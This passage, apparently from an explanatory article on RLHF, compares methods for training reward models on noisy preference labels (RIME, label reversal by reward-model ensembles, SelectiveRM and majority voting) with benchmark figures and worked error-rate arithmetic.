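| Walker | 692 | 838 | 185 | 121 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 602 | – | – |
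| Quadruped | 209 | 416 | 412 | 263 |
| Button Press | 50% | 86% | 50 points | 14 points |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 52% | – | – |
| Hammer | 26% | 42% | 11 points | 14 points |

RIME prevented about a third of the performance lost to wrong labels on Walker and Quadruped, and 70% on Button Press, where PEBBLE seems to have memorised wrong labels. It made no difference on Cheetah. On Hammer, where results vary widely between runs, RIME scored higher than PEBBLE with and without label errors, but the errors lowered both methods' scores by about the same amount.

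Cheng and colleagues also added simpler remedies to PEBBLE with 30% of the preference labels wrong. Dropping the labels with the largest losses, up to 30% of the total, raised success on Button Press from 22% to 74%, close to RIME's 80%, though that limit happened to match the true error rate. A loss based on absolute error, which has the same ideal solution as Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, reached 71%. Label smoothing reached only 28% and did not help on Walker, Quadruped or Hammer, much as cDPO failed to help language models.

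### How a filter goes wrong

When the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the correct label for that pair looks like an error. On Button Press, RIME's lower threshold settled at 0.71, so it discarded nearly every label its reward model disagreed with. Some of those labels could have corrected the model. Gao and colleagues' filter avoided this problem by using the gold model's confidence, which developers don't have in practice.

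The filter can therefore reinforce the reward model's early mistakes. It keeps the labels that agree with them, and training on those labels makes the model more confident. RIME's warm start is meant to prevent this. While the agent explores, the reward model learns to predict the bonus the agent gets for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it has already trained on some of the task's range of behaviour before the first label arrives.

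On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, the filter alone raised PEBBLE's return only from 431 to 457, less than the warm start alone did. Using both raised it to 741.

Badly chosen thresholds did even more harm. With a fixed lower threshold of 0.5, the return on Walker was 98, far below the 431 that PEBBLE reached with no filter. When the model gives each choice in a pair a 50% chance, either label has a surprise of 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. Cheng and colleagues tried five fixed thresholds. On Walker, only the threshold of 1.1 did better than no filter, and only slightly, but on Button Press all five did.

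Filters also need more labels when the error rate is high. When Cheng and colleagues used only as many labels as they had for low error rates, RIME's return on Quadruped fell from 484 at a 10% error rate to 117 at 30%, about the same as PEBBLE's 125. Its success rate on Hammer fell to 2%. Doubling the labels raised the Quadruped return to 301.

At higher error rates, extra labels stopped helping much. On Walker, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels raised RIME's return only from 498 to 555 when 40% were wrong, and from 164 to 313 when 45% were. Yet 10,000 labels with 40% wrong carry about as much information as 400 correct ones, and PEBBLE reached 877 with 500 correct labels. The data probably still held enough information to learn to walk well, but RIME's filter could no longer separate the good labels from the bad. Li and colleagues found that the filter also struggles at lower error rates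 when the errors fall on pairs that the reward model scores as nearly equal.

RIME trained a simulated robot to do several backflips in a row using 100 labels from the five students, even though nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with the expert reward. Those disagreements were probably not random, because random flips at that rate would have made the 100 labels only as informative as four clean ones.

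### Letting several reward models vote

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, use disagreement with the label as a reason to rewrite it. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, showing each one the pairs in a different order, and defined a pair's preference strength as:

strength = average over the ten models of [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]

A negative value means the models, on average, favour the response the annotator rejected. About a quarter of the training pairs had negative values, even though the models had trained on those labels. The strongest pairs included a refusal to give out a singer's home address. One of the weakest consisted of two nearly identical questions about what kind of running plan the user wanted.

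To check the measure, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label held-out pairs and sorted them by strength. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 weakest. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength ranked pairs worse than guessing, and reversing the labels in those tenths made the models much better.

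Reversing suspect labels is riskier than discarding them. Discarding them lowers the error rate if they are wrong more often than average, but reversing them lowers it only if more than half are wrong. Suppose 25% of all labels are wrong, and a filter flags 20% of the dataset. If 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, discarding them leaves an error rate of 16%, and reversing them leaves 21%. If all the flagged labels were wrong, reversing them would cut the rate to 5% without losing any data.

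Reversing or smoothing the labels of suspect pairs made PPO steadier. Without a KL penalty, policies trained on the ordinary reward model began to drift rapidly and unevenly from the starting model late in training, while those trained on the reward models with changed labels moved away at a constant rate. GPT-4 also judged the latter policies' answers to be better, clearly so on harmful prompts and by a smaller margin on ordinary requests.

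The ten models share one set of labels, so their vote can remove isolated mistakes but not a bias that runs through the data. The ordinary reward model matched the original held-out labels better than the models trained on relabelled data did. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to noise, but random flips in new data can't be predicted, so it must have learned some pattern in the annotators' choices that is absent from GPT-4's judgments. That pattern could be a systematic error or a real human preference that GPT-4's judgments don't reflect. For the same reason, a developer who tunes a remedy on held-out labels from the same annotators may choose the model that best copies their biases.

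### Comparing a label with its neighbours

SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, judges a label partly by what the reward model predicts for similar responses. It works on single responses marked good or bad, not on pairs. A frozen language model turns each response into a list of numbers z, and the method calculates the cost of matching the label on response i with the prediction for response j:

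cost = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + mismatch between label i and prediction j

SelectiveRM assigns a cost to matching each label with a prediction. The cost is low when the responses are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. An optimal-transport algorithm then finds the set of matches with the lowest total cost. Ordinary optimal transport must match every label, but SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of them, leaves out those with the highest costs, and trains on the rest. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the error rate that Cleanlab estimates.

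Researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and measured how much of the variation in the correct test labels each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Standard training | Best rival method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 9% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 46% | 46% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64% | 75% | 77% |

The best of about 15 other methods for noisy labels achieved most of SelectiveRM's improvement over standard training. As the flip rate rose from 5% to 20%, SelectiveRM's figures fell only modestly, from 38% to 31% on HelpSteer and by less than two points on the other two datasets. Pan and colleagues did not test rates near 40%.

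The gains were smaller when the reward models were used to train a policy. After 20 steps of GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers on the HarmBench test was 72.7% with the standard reward model and 74.5% with SelectiveRM. On a test of toxic requests, the share was 21.7% with the standard model and 26.8% with SelectiveRM. LLaMA2-7B, which was safer to begin with, gained one to four points on three such tests.

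SelectiveRM depends on the κ estimate, and Cleanlab's 39% for HH-RLHF is probably far too high, so using it would discard many good labels. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. For example, if annotators mark every long, confident answer as good, each false label has neighbours that match it.

### Asking three people instead of one

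Developers can reduce errors before training by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping the majority choice. If three annotators err independently at rate ε, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

majority error = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

If three labels are each wrong independently with probability ε = 0.25, exactly two are wrong 14.1% of the time and all three are wrong 1.6% of the time, so taking the majority vote lowers the error rate from 25% to about 16%.

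| Error rate of one annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% |

Voting helps least when the error rate is highest. It also costs three or five times as much per pair, and the money may be better spent on labelling new pairs. Suppose a developer can afford 300,000 labels with a 25% error rate. The sample-cost factor makes one label on each of 300,000 pairs worth 75,000 clean labels. Three votes on each of 100,000 pairs are worth only 47,000, because voting reduces both a two-to-one majority and a unanimous one to a single label. Voting makes more sense when new pairs are scarce, or when the reward model memorises its labels and the error rate matters more than the amount of information. Keeping all three labels preserves the difference between a narrow and a unanimous verdict,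 and tracking each annotator's reliability extracts still more information from them.

The calculation assumes independent errors. If 60% of annotators fall for the same confident but false answer, a majority vote of three will pick it 65% of the time. Hossain and colleagues' AI judges shared so many mistakes that voting didn't help on safety questions. Voting also underrepresents honest minority views, since a view that 30% of people hold wins a vote of three only 22% of the time.

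### When most labels are wrong

As with reversed annotators, labels alone cannot show whether a method has learned the right reward or its opposite. In the presidential example, the labels look the same whether the true gap favours Ramaphosa and 25% of labels are flipped, or it favours Zuma by the same amount and 75% are flipped. Robust DPO and UDPO rule out the second explanation by assuming that the flip rate ε is below one half. RIME, Dr. DPO and majority voting in effect assume the same, because they follow whatever pattern most labels support. If more than half the labels are flipped, all these methods help the model learn the wrong reward more efficiently.

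A few labels from a trusted source can show whether a reward model ranks most pairs correctly or most pairs backwards. A model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly should match about 14 of 20 trusted labels, while one that ranks 30% correctly should match about 6. But this test checks only the dataset as a whole. If most labels are wrong on one topic and right everywhere else, the reward model will pass unless the trusted labels include that topic.
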